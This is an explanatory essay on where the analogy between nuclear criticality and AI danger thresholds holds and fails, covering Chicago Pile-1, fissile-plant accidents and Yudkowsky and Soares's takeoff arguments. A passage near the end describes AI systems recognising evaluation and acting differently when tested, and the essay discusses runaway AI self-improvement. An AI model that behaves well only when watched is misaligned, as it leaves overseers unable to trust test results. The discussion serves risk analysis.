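# Where the comparison between nuclear criticality and AI danger thresholds breaks down

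## Nuclear criticality and its use as a comparison for AI

Nuclear criticality is the condition in which a nuclear chain reaction just sustains itself. A heap of uranium below this point gives off only a little heat and radiation, but above it the reaction grows until something stops it. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence have made the comparison for many years. They say AI systems may keep improving without a serious accident, pass a point that nobody has identified, and become dangerous soon afterwards. Whether the comparison holds depends on physical details that this simple description leaves out.

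### Neutrons, generations and k

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, while others escape the material or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a generation as the life of a group of neutrons from their birth to the fissions they cause.

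The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If there are N neutrons at the start, there are N × kⁿ after n generations. So after 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 366 at k = 0.99 and grow to about 2,705 at k = 1.01. At k = 1 the number stays at 1,000, and the material is critical. Material with k below 1 is subcritical, and any burst of neutrons in it dies out.

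An individual neutron behaves the same way whether k is just below 1 or just above it. If two piles start with 1,000 neutrons each, one with k = 0.999 and the other with k = 1.001, they hold about 905 and 1,105 neutrons after 100 generations and might still look similar. After 10,000 generations, the first has almost none and the second has about 22 million. The difference between the two sides of the threshold becomes obvious only after many generations, and how long that takes depends on how quickly one generation follows another.

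Critical mass is the amount of fissile material that brings k to exactly 1. It depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings, so the amount of uranium alone does not determine whether it is safe. For a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal, the critical mass is about 52 kilograms, a ball 17 centimetres across. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it leaks the fewest neutrons. A uranium solution in a cylinder a fifth as high as it is wide needs about three and a half times as much uranium as the same solution in a sphere. Doubling the metal's density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. A reflector, a layer of material that bounces escaping neutrons back, also lowers it. For uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, the critical mass drops from over 780 kilograms bare to 144 kilograms inside 15 centimetres of beryllium. Water can make the largest difference. Its hydrogen slows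 neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so about a kilogram of the isotope can be enough in a solution of the right concentration.

The speed of the reaction depends on a small minority of neutrons that are released late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gives the figures in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Every 100 fissions of uranium-235 release 242 neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Another 1.58, about 0.65 percent of the total, come out an average of ten seconds later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. As long as the chain reaction can't sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, their delay limits how fast it can grow. Yudkowsky rounds the average lifetime of a neutron to a tenth of a second, which makes 1,200 generations in two minutes. At k = 1.0006, the value in the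 first reactor, 1,200 generations multiply the neutron count by 1.0006 to the power of 1,200, or roughly 2. The count therefore doubles about every two minutes, which leaves a person plenty of time to push in a control rod.

Once k passes about 1.0065, the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the neutrons released at the instant of fission can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. If k for prompt neutrons alone exceeds 1 by 0.0006, the neutron count doubles every tenth of a second. In *Criticality and time constants*, Craig (2006) calculates that a larger excess, k = 1.01 with a thousandth of a second per generation, increases the count 22,000-fold in one second. No operator can respond that quickly, so a person can control the reactor only within a margin of about two thirds of one percent in k above critical.

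A pile can go prompt critical without exploding like a nuclear bomb, though popular accounts tend to confuse the two. In a weapon, conventional explosives compress the material until k reaches about 2.3, the figure *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives. A pile slightly past prompt critical heats up, and in most designs the heat lowers k, so the pile may settle at a higher temperature or may wreck itself first. Behavior also doesn't change abruptly at k = 1.0065 in every material. In experiments with fissile solutions, bursts that stopped just short of prompt critical and bursts that went just past it followed much the same course, with a first spike and then a series of weaker ones.

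### How the comparison reached AI

The comparison between nuclear criticality and AI is about as old as the idea of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) likened an idea presented to a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it may grow until it destroys the pile. Turing judged that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He wondered whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. At about the same time, the mathematician John von Neumann described a related idea, a "critical size" of complexity below which an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012).

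Neither man was writing about accidents, and the statistician I. J. Good was not either in the passage people usually quote. He reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in a volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky compared Good's intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. He was answering the objection that fifty years of slow AI research gave no reason to expect a sudden leap, and he offered the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, as a "loosely analogous historical surprise". Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it was running, its reactions happened at the speed of neutrons. He thought it was similarly a mistake to infer the speed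 of a finished AI from the speed of AI research. He also drew a lesson from k: an AI's self-improvement will die out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, but not if it leads to 1.0006. The pile's behaviour had changed even though the physicists added material slowly and steadily. Yudkowsky also imagined a world whose cars and ships ran on subcritical lumps of enriched uranium before anyone had thought of a chain reaction. He was arguing that computers are already everywhere, and that we lack only the knowledge that would take us into the risky regime.

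Five years later, Yudkowsky was more careful. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* says that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intends no argument by analogy; he uses the pile as a simple process to start from. He treats k as a return on investment, meaning how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If k is below 1, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if each equal step in performance needs exponentially more computing power, an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which the world economy speeds up over years as AI systems take on more of its work. If k is far above 1 and the returns are prompt, there is an explosion, in which an AI rewrites its own software or gets more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky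 thought the explosion most likely but did not claim to have calculated it. He wrote that the reactor's physicists could say at which step the curve would stop levelling off, but that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to do the same for AI.

By then the comparison had also come to mean that AI would appear as abruptly as nuclear weapons did, a meaning its author never gave it. This is an easy mistake for anyone who only vaguely remembers that AI is supposed to be like nuclear weapons. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight; by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argued that the analogy concerns one pile's quick passage from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not the jump in explosive power between generations of weapons. That jump happened because engineers moved from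 chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different size with nothing in between, and she saw no obvious counterpart in AI.

Grace also checked whether the two kinds of suddenness might share a cause. A bomb doesn't work at all without a critical mass, which might be why no weak atomic bombs came first. Given the dates, this is at most a small part of the explanation. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if the weapons had grown stronger gradually over those seven years, the period would have contained roughly a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. Her correction makes the comparison much narrower. It applies to what a single system, or a single process of improvement, might do as it grows, and is not evidence about when AI will become powerful.

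The comparison reached its widest audience in 2025, with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they use the multiplication factor, k, to answer people who are reassured by charts of smooth AI progress. k also moves smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and no new kind of neutron appears once it passes 1. They call this a "threshold effect". As evidence that intelligence has one too, they cite the human brain, which evolved in small steps and is built much like a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger.

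The human case is a single lineage, observed once and after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what made the difference. If it was language, or the ability to pass knowledge on, then AI systems have had some of it from the start, and we may not learn much about them from the human case. They also say their main thesis doesn't depend on thresholds, because they think machines that slowly became better than people at predicting and steering the world would lead to the same outcome. Whether there are thresholds does affect how much warning people would get.

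### Two claims in one picture

People who compare AI to a uranium pile are usually making two separate claims. The first is that a small increase can change behaviour abruptly. The second is that a period of operation without a serious accident provides no information about conditions beyond the threshold.

The claim that the threshold is abrupt depends on feedback. In a chain reaction, neutrons produce more neutrons, so the effect of a tiny change in the multiplication factor k compounds. Yudkowsky applied the comparison to AI that improves AI, which has the same feedback structure, so the comparison has at least some basis there. Other AI dangers lack this feedback. If a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, that help does not produce more help, and nothing corresponds to k. There may still be a point beyond which such a system can cause a catastrophe, but anyone who claims this threshold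 is abrupt needs a different reason.

Policy arguments rely most on the claim about clean records, which is hard to dispute in the nuclear case. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, says that a large pile does not behave like the smaller heaps that came before it. A hundred heaps would stay quiet whether the threshold lay one brick ahead or a thousand, so their quiet does not show how close it is.

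The claim that nothing can be learned below the threshold holds only when the sole evidence is that nothing has gone wrong. In a subcritical pile, the neutron level rises with each increase in the multiplication factor k, then settles at a higher plateau. Anyone with a neutron counter and a theory to interpret its readings can learn a great deal from these plateaus.

Either claim can also hold without the other. An operator approaching an abrupt threshold may still see it coming if he takes measurements along the way. With asbestos, the risk rises gradually with exposure and there is no sharp threshold, but a workforce's first ten healthy years are weak evidence of safety because the diseases take decades to appear.

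### The questions to ask of each case

So the useful thing to know about any supposed danger threshold, in a reactor or in a language model, is which of these properties it has. Four questions get at that:

1. Could anyone calculate the threshold beforehand?
2. Is it sharp?
3. Does it depend on behaviour?
4. What did the clean record show?

Calculating a threshold is different from setting one. AI developers and regulators set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. Such a threshold can be precise even if nobody knows how far it is from the point of catastrophe. A calculation like the one for nuclear criticality starts from an understanding of the mechanism and produces a number that can turn out to be wrong.

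Whether a threshold is sharp depends on the timescale, as the piles at 0.999 and 1.001 illustrate. A threshold that looks gradual to someone watching by the second may look abrupt to an inspector who visits once a year. The practical test is whether people have time to notice and act.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if someone pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium bricks, the bricks will not try to push it back out. People around the uranium have misbehaved, but the material has no propensities, meaning tendencies to do one thing rather than another depending on its situation. An AI system does have propensities, and they can differ from its abilities. Two equally able systems may therefore be on opposite sides of a danger threshold, and a system may cross it when its instructions or surroundings change, even if its abilities do not improve.

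An accident-free record needs the closest scrutiny because it has several possible explanations. The system may have been far from the threshold, or close to it and lucky. It may also have been capable of harm, but nobody had yet tried to use it that way. Each explanation supports a different forecast for the next increase in scale, and we can't tell which is correct from the absence of accidents alone.

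## Chicago Pile-1, 1942: a threshold predicted and approached by measurement

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, went critical on 2 December 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built it in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. The American government wanted reactors to make plutonium for bombs, but nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction could sustain itself. So Fermi had to approach a threshold that no one had crossed, in the middle of a large city. He knew roughly where the threshold lay before he started, and his estimate became much more exact as the work progressed.

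### Testing the recipe in small piles

The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many with lumps of uranium inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons, as water would. The value of k depends partly on the recipe, meaning the spacing of the lumps and the purity of the materials, since impurities absorb neutrons. It also depends on size, because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. With a poor enough recipe, even an endless pile would have k below 1, so adding bricks could never bring it to criticality. The recipe for Fermi's first attempt, at Columbia University in 1941, would have given a k of only 0.87 even in an endless pile.

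The team could measure a recipe without building anything that might go critical. They stacked a column about two and a half metres square and three metres high and put a neutron source near the bottom. At several heights they placed foils of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. The neutron count falls exponentially with height, and it falls more slowly if the uranium replaces more of the neutrons lost on the way up. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, sets out the method, which for k close to 1 comes down to

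k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

b is the height over which the count falls by a factor of about 2.7, a is the effective width of the column, and L² reflects how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. For one recipe, a was 256.9 centimetres, b was 62.74 centimetres and L² was 712 square centimetres, so an endless pile would have k = 1.032. Purer graphite raised this to 1.039, and replacing uranium oxide with uranium metal raised it to 1.07. The two terms in the bracket are nearly equal, so a small percentage error in either causes a much larger percentage error in k − 1.

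According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the project built thirty subcritical piles, each too small to sustain a chain reaction, before the final one. The team used foils inside these piles to take the measurements it needed to design a larger one.

### How a neutron count gives the distance to the threshold

Uranium always emits a few neutrons, because some of its nuclei split without any outside cause. Suppose a source like this adds 1,000 neutrons in every generation to a pile with k = 0.5. The 1,000 from the previous generation have produced 500, the 1,000 from the generation before that have dwindled to 250, and so on. The count settles at 1,000 + 500 + 250 + ..., which comes to 2,000. In general the pile multiplies its source by

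M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

M is therefore 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the count keeps rising as long as k stays at 1.

The reciprocal, 1/M, is easier to use as a warning than M, because most of M's rise comes at the very end. Since 1/M equals 1 − k, it falls to zero when the pile goes critical. In an invented example, 1/M is 0.60 at 20 layers, 0.40 at 30 and 0.20 at 40. It falls by 0.02 per layer, so a straight line through the readings reaches zero at 50 layers. Two readings are enough to make the forecast, and the third tests it. Nobody needs to know the critical size beforehand, because 1/M is zero at the threshold for every pile.

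Fermi had to adapt this method because his only neutron source was the uranium itself, so the source grew with the pile. If a recipe would give k of exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile, the count at the centre of a finite pile would rise with the square of its radius. Fermi therefore divided the square of the effective radius, R², by the count A from an indium foil that the team left near the centre overnight. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that this ratio would stay constant for such a recipe, but for one with a higher k it would fall to zero as the pile approached criticality.

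The table shows some of Fermi's readings. The last column, calculated from them, gives the layer at which a straight line through each row and the row above it reaches zero.

| Layers built | Foil count per minute (A) | R²/A | Forecast of critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
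| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56. The early straight-line forecasts all predict too low a layer because the real curve flattens as it falls, so anyone relying on them would have slowed down too soon. That is the safer mistake, but the method doesn't guarantee that errors will be in that direction. A counter too close to a strong separate source mostly counts neutrons straight from the source and hardly registers the multiplication until late in the approach, so the predicted layer is too high.

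The calculation made before construction was much further off. The team had planned a full sphere of about 75 layers. They worried mainly that it would fail to go critical, and had hung a rubberised tent around it so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons. The pile needed only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Part of the gap was a deliberate margin in the design, but Fermi also concluded that the small-pile experiments had put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. Because the team took readings as they built, they knew before the pile was half finished that it would go critical early. Without those readings, a crew following the plans would have passed the critical point with nearly twenty layers still to lay.

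### The approach on 2 December

Well before layer 56, the team slid strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to measure how close the pile was to going critical. They stopped building at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size. On the evening of 1 December, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson found from measurements that the pile would start if they removed the cadmium. They had agreed to wait for Fermi, so they locked the cadmium in place and left the start-up for the morning.

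The next day Fermi had a colleague pull out the last rod a little at a time. After each step the count rose and levelled off, and Fermi predicted each new level beforehand. Shortly before lunch an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the last rod out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project in Chicago, that this time the count would not level off. It kept rising, and Fermi ended the run when the pile's power reached about half a watt.

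The threshold was mathematically sharp, but the people crossing it had plenty of time. Fermi found that when a control strip was a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took hours to change appreciably, because of the delayed neutrons. Operators could hold the pile steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two every so often, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Putting a counter in the pile also did not change how the uranium behaved.

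### Checking the popular account

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that Fermi brought k to 1.0006, that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and that it rose about 16,000-fold. Fermi confirms the first figure, but the other two are less certain.

Fermi says in one place that, with all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about every minute, and in another that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. A relaxation time is normally the time for a change by a factor of 2.7, so a relaxation time of two minutes would mean doubling in less than a minute and a half. Smyth, in the official summary of the work, defines it as the doubling time, which may be where the two-minute figure comes from.

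Sources put the length of the run anywhere from four and a half to 28 minutes. *The First Reactor* says the observers watched for 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m., and the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* also gives 28 minutes. But a footnote in *The First Reactor*, citing Anderson, moves the start to 3:36 and calls that the accepted official time, which would make the run 17 minutes long if it ended at 3:53. Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to the Chicago laboratory, treats the 28 minutes as the time it took to reach a self-sustaining reaction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) says Fermi shut the pile off after less than five minutes, and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says it ran critical for four and a half.

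The 16,000-fold figure seems to have been calculated from the doubling time, since 28 minutes at two minutes per doubling gives 14 doublings, and 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384. But it is hard to reconcile with the final power. By Fermi's conversion, half a watt corresponds to about 2.2 million counts per minute on the foil at the centre. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have had to start at about 130 counts per minute, which the unfinished pile had already passed by layer 25. The pile was almost critical just before the last pull of the rod, so its count must have been far higher by then, and the true rise was almost certainly much smaller than 16,000-fold.

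None of this undermines the supplement's main point, that Fermi understood the process and predicted what it would do. But he kept the pile safe by stopping construction at layer 57, not, as the supplement says, by choosing not to pull the rod out further once k reached 1.0006. That was the value with all the cadmium out, so nobody could have raised k further with the rods. At that value, the pile was about a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

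Yudkowsky and Soares also credit understanding with averting disaster, and contrast it with visible safety measures, of which they say the pile had very few. But the pile had three automatic circuits, each with its own neutron detector, and any one of them could send in all the safety rods in about two seconds. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding another rod, and three more stood by to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Understanding made this equipment adequate, because two seconds is quick enough when the neutron count takes a minute or more to double, but far too slow for a pile past prompt critical.

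### What AI testing would need

In December 1942, Fermi had no accident record to consult, and his confidence came from the neutron count. The earliest accident listed in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) happened in February 1945.

To do the same for AI, testers would need a quantity that they can measure while a system is still harmless and whose value at the danger threshold they know in advance. Test scores meet only the first condition. Testers can plot models' scores on a biology exam against the computing power used to train them and extend the line to 100 percent, but the danger threshold might lie at 70 percent, or beyond anything the exam covers, or depend on skills it leaves out. A capability threshold doesn't solve this, because developers choose the number, whereas zero on Fermi's graph followed from the physics. The most promising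 candidate is the return on AI research done by AI, which Yudkowsky compared to k, because a value of 1 would mark the point where improvement becomes self-sustaining.

The steps between measurements also have to be small compared with the distance left to the threshold. In the invented example, someone who took a reading at 30 layers and then added 25 at once would go from k = 0.6 to k = 1.1, passing both critical and prompt critical with no reading in between. It helps that AI developers can test a model partway through training, but those tests don't cover new tools or instructions that the finished model gets later.

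The measurement must also not change what it measures. An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. A low reading might then mean that the system is far from the threshold, or only that it behaves well in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares say people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. That seems right, although a warning may not require full understanding. Fermi's advance calculation was wrong by almost twenty layers, but he still stopped in the right place because he could count neutrons as the pile grew.

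### Where the calculations went wrong

Other nuclear calculations were much less accurate. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum on whether a bomb of pure uranium-235 was possible. They estimated that a sphere with a radius of about 2.1 centimetres, weighing some 600 grams, would be critical. The measured critical mass is about 52 kilograms, nearly ninety times as much.

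Frisch and Peierls reasoned correctly about the chain reaction, but they guessed one of the inputs. Nobody had separated enough uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it, and they assumed that nearly every collision would do so. A fast neutron actually travels much further through the metal before it causes a fission, so the critical sphere is about four times as wide as they calculated. That makes its volume about 64 times as large, and the metal is also denser than they assumed, which raises the mass further. They had underestimated the threshold, whereas the plan for the Chicago pile had overestimated it. Knowing the right theory was therefore not enough to tell whether the true threshold was above or below the estimate.

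On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got about fifteen, because they had treated lithium-7, the more plentiful of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, as inert. They had counted only on lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. But the fast neutrons from fusion also break up lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the surrounding uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

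A neutron count protects against some omissions of this kind because it registers the combined effect of everything in the pile, including whatever the theory has left out. This is how Fermi's team discovered that their recipe was better than they had calculated. But the count can't register a process that starts only at higher power. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an unknown process of this sort that raised k as the reaction grew could have surprised Fermi. He reduced this risk by ending the first run at half a watt. Ten days later he took the pile to 200 watts and stopped there to avoid exposing people outside the building to more radiation.

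## Fissile-material plants, 1943 to 1999: accidents despite a known limit

Fermi's team meant to take Chicago Pile-1 critical, but most work with fissile material since then has aimed to prevent criticality. In plants that dissolve, purify and cast uranium and plutonium, every vessel is supposed to stay subcritical. The workers, who usually aren't physicists, may stand at arm's length from enough material to start a chain reaction. They have started one by mistake in 22 known cases, which McLaughlin and colleagues describe in a review that Los Alamos National Laboratory issued in 2000.

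Twenty-one of the accidents happened in solutions or slurries and only one in solid metal. Water lowers the critical mass, and liquids are harder to control than solids because they leak and flow to unexpected places, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper from the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee.

### Ten clean years, then fourteen accidents

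The first large American plants started up in 1943, and the industry ran for about ten years without a reported accident. The rates below are calculated from the dates in the review.

| Period | Years | Accidents | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1952 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1958–1965 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 1966–1999 | 34 | 6 | 0.18 |

McLaughlin and colleagues put the accident rate at about one a year in each of Russia and the United States around 1960, and about one every ten years since the mid-1960s. The later rate fits a single country better than the whole world, which had nearly two accidents per decade.

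Suppose a plant manager had asked at the start of 1953 what ten clean years proved. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and with T = 10, λ ≈ 0.3 per year

The manager could therefore have said, with 95 percent confidence, that the plants would have no more than about one accident every three years, or 0.3 per year. At that rate, they should have had two or three accidents from 1958 to 1965, but they had 14, or 1.75 per year. Those were the worst eight years, but the average from 1953 to 1999, 0.47 per year, was also above the bound. Luck alone doesn't explain the accident-free first decade. At 1.75 accidents per year, the chance of ten years without one is about one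 in 40 million.

So the rate had changed, and the bound holds only for a constant rate. In the first decade there was little material and individual operations were small. Then production and the scale of operations grew enormously, without a matching increase in attention to criticality. This made the calendar year the wrong unit for measuring the accident rate. If the risk was constant per kilogram handled, ten years without an accident ruled out only a rate of more than three accidents per amount of material handled in that decade. An industry that later handled that much every year could have had a rate of three accidents a year without contradicting its early record. The early years may have been even weaker evidence than this, because a plant that holds less than a critical mass can't have a criticality accident, whatever mistakes its workers make.

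### Mayak, 16 December 1965

Mayak, a Soviet weapons complex in the Urals, had seven of the 22 accidents. The one in December 1965 happened in a building that recovered uranium from residues, such as casting leftovers, which usually contained less than 1 percent uranium by weight. Workers roasted the residue to turn the uranium into oxide, then dissolved it in acid in a 100-litre vessel. The vessel was wide enough for its contents to go critical, so safety depended on a rule limiting it to 0.3 kilograms of uranium.

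On 15 December a supervisor broke the safety rules by telling an operator to roast batch 1726, which contained more than 1 percent uranium, in a furnace reserved for low-uranium residue. The operator took a sample, but before the result came back, the batch went to a glovebox full of residue due to be dissolved in acid. The laboratory found that the batch was 44 percent uranium and wrote this in its own book, but did not send the figure to the recovery area.

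Another operator noticed that the result for batch 1726 was missing and telephoned the laboratory, which gave him the result for batch 1826, 0.32 percent. He wrote that figure on batch 1726's card and container label. The next day someone loaded 5 kilograms of batch 1726 into the vessel. According to the label, this contained 16 grams of uranium. It actually contained about 2.2 kilograms, more than seven times the limit.

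The acid should have worked for at least an hour and a half, with constant mixing, but the crew stopped after 40 minutes because the glovebox was due for cleaning before the next shift. About ten minutes later the nearest alarm sounded briefly. Alarms farther away then sounded, and everyone went to an underground tunnel.

The chain reaction came in eleven bursts, about 15 to 20 minutes apart. At first, the response team could not tell which vessel was critical. After the ninth burst they piped a cadmium solution into a neighbouring vessel, but a tenth burst followed, so they concluded that they had probably treated the wrong one. Two operators then ran in, one after the other, to open a way into the right vessel. After the eleventh burst, an engineer dropped in a crumpled ball of cadmium foil, taking care not to disturb the liquid. The foil dissolved and absorbed enough neutrons to end the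 reaction. Nobody received more than about 0.3 rem, roughly what a person gets from natural sources in a year.

### Tokaimura, 30 September 1999

The last accident in the review happened at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Three workers were preparing 16.8 kilograms of uranium as a solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8 percent uranium-235, and the limit for such material was 2.4 kilograms per batch, so the job took seven batches.

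JCO's licence required workers to dissolve each batch in a dedicated vessel and store the solution in tall columns too narrow for the solution to go critical. The company's own written procedure already departed from this by having workers dissolve the uranium in open steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The three workers then made a far more dangerous change by pouring the solution into a precipitation tank 45 centimetres across instead of the columns. The columns were awkward to empty because the tap was only about 10 centimetres above the floor. The tank had a stirrer, and it was much easier to fill bottles from it.

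The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning, with no sign of trouble. They began the seventh at about 10:35 and had nearly finished when the radiation alarms sounded. Only 183 grams of uranium remained in the flask, so the tank held about 16.6 kilograms, almost seven times the limit for one batch, though no single batch had exceeded that limit. The same 45 litres would have been far below critical in the columns.

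The reaction went on for nearly twenty hours, partly because JCO had made no preparations for a criticality accident. According to its licence, such an accident was not a credible event, and specialists had to bring neutron detectors from other sites. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Teams of workers with strict exposure limits drained part of the water from outside the building and forced out the rest with argon gas. This stopped the reaction, and workers then added boric acid, a neutron absorber, to keep it from restarting. The worker holding the funnel died after 82 days and the one pouring after 210. The third left hospital after almost three months.

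JCO's managers and the regulators could have calculated the danger but dismissed it, and the review blames this attitude for the poor checking of procedures and equipment. Japan had had no such accident before, which may have contributed to their confidence, but that record contained no information about what would happen if seven batches went into the wrong tank.

### Correct physics, unknown contents

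McLaughlin and colleagues attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist and found no new physics in any of them. Hand calculations in *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) also confirmed that the reported conditions of the 21 accidents known before Tokaimura were credible. For the first accident, at Mayak in March 1953, investigators calculated that the vessel would go critical with 825 grams of plutonium in 30 litres of solution. Their best estimate of its actual contents was 848 grams in 31 litres.

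But the two operators had expected 624 grams. Someone had earlier moved 5 litres of solution into the vessel without recording it, and investigators never found out who. The plant's limit was 500 grams per vessel. Ignoring it had done no visible harm until that day, and three other vessels were already over it, according to the plant's log.

The building had no criticality alarm, and neither man had any training in criticality. When they saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot, they moved the liquid elsewhere, reported nothing and carried on with the shift. Managers learned of the accident two days later, when one of the men fell ill. A weaker burst in a building like this could have gone unnoticed, so some early accidents may be missing from the record.

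Operators could lose track of a vessel's contents even when they followed the rules. At Mayak in 1957 the operator kept to the procedures, which limited each batch to 800 grams of uranium, but a crust had been building up inside a vessel that was hard to see into. After the accident, which killed the operator, workers recovered 3.06 kilograms of uranium-235 from the vessel. Radiation staff had routinely checked for uranium build-up from outside with gamma-ray instruments and had reported no increase. Unlike Fermi's neutron count, which rose because his pile was approaching criticality, the gamma readings had no such link to k.

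At Windscale in England in 1970, plutonium built up in about 40 litres of solvent trapped in a vessel, perhaps for as long as two years. The solvent took a little more plutonium from each batch that passed through. Each batch was safe by itself, and the trap that held the solvent was there to protect against contamination. McLaughlin and colleagues use this case to argue that it is not feasible to calculate the probability of a criticality accident in a specific process. A specialist can calculate whether given contents will go critical in a given vessel, but the accident rate depends on how often the contents are not what people think they are.

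Physicists could calculate the threshold, but a plant's accident-free record still did not show whether it was operating safely. At Fermi's pile, the people who understood the chain reaction also read the neutron counter. In the plants, specialists understood criticality but operators handled the vessels, and for long periods neither group knew what the vessels contained.

In late 1958, Los Alamos staff were planning to replace the large tanks in the plutonium recovery area with narrow pipes, which would take another six to eight months. The laboratory considered procedural controls acceptable until then because they had worked for more than seven years. Its criticality safety committee reviewed the area about a month before the accident. By the calculation above, seven years without an accident rule out only rates higher than about 0.43 per year. Even if nothing about the work changed, the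 chance of an accident within the next eight months could have been as high as one in four.

On 30 December an operator switched on the stirrer in one of the tanks. Nobody there knew that the tank held more than a trace of plutonium, but plutonium-rich solids had washed into it, and 3.1 kilograms of plutonium had collected in a layer of solvent 203 millimetres deep. The layer would go critical at 210 millimetres. The stirrer pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the layer in the middle enough to make it critical. The operator, who was looking in through a sight glass, received a dose that killed him 36 hours later.

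### Vessels that cannot go critical

Calculation was most useful when engineers built the answer into the equipment. A narrow enough pipe leaks so many neutrons that k stays below 1 however long or full the pipe is. Engineers call this favourable geometry. A mass limit works only if the operator knows how much uranium is present, but a pipe designed for the richest solution the plant can produce is safe even if the operator is wrong about the amount.

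An accident at a plant in Idaho in 1959 shows how much the shape of the container matters. About 34 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was safe in solution in a bank of pipes 12.5 centimetres across. When operators blew air through the pipes to mix the solution, they pushed the liquid too high and accidentally started a siphon. Some 200 litres ran into a 15,400-litre waste tank that already held water, where the same uranium went critical and boiled away nearly half the liquid.

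Under the double-contingency principle, the field's other main safeguard, designers should ensure that a criticality accident is possible only if at least two unlikely, independent failures happen at the same time. If each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year, the chance of both is about one in a million. The Idaho pipes did not meet this principle because a single mistake with the air valve was enough to move the uranium out of them.

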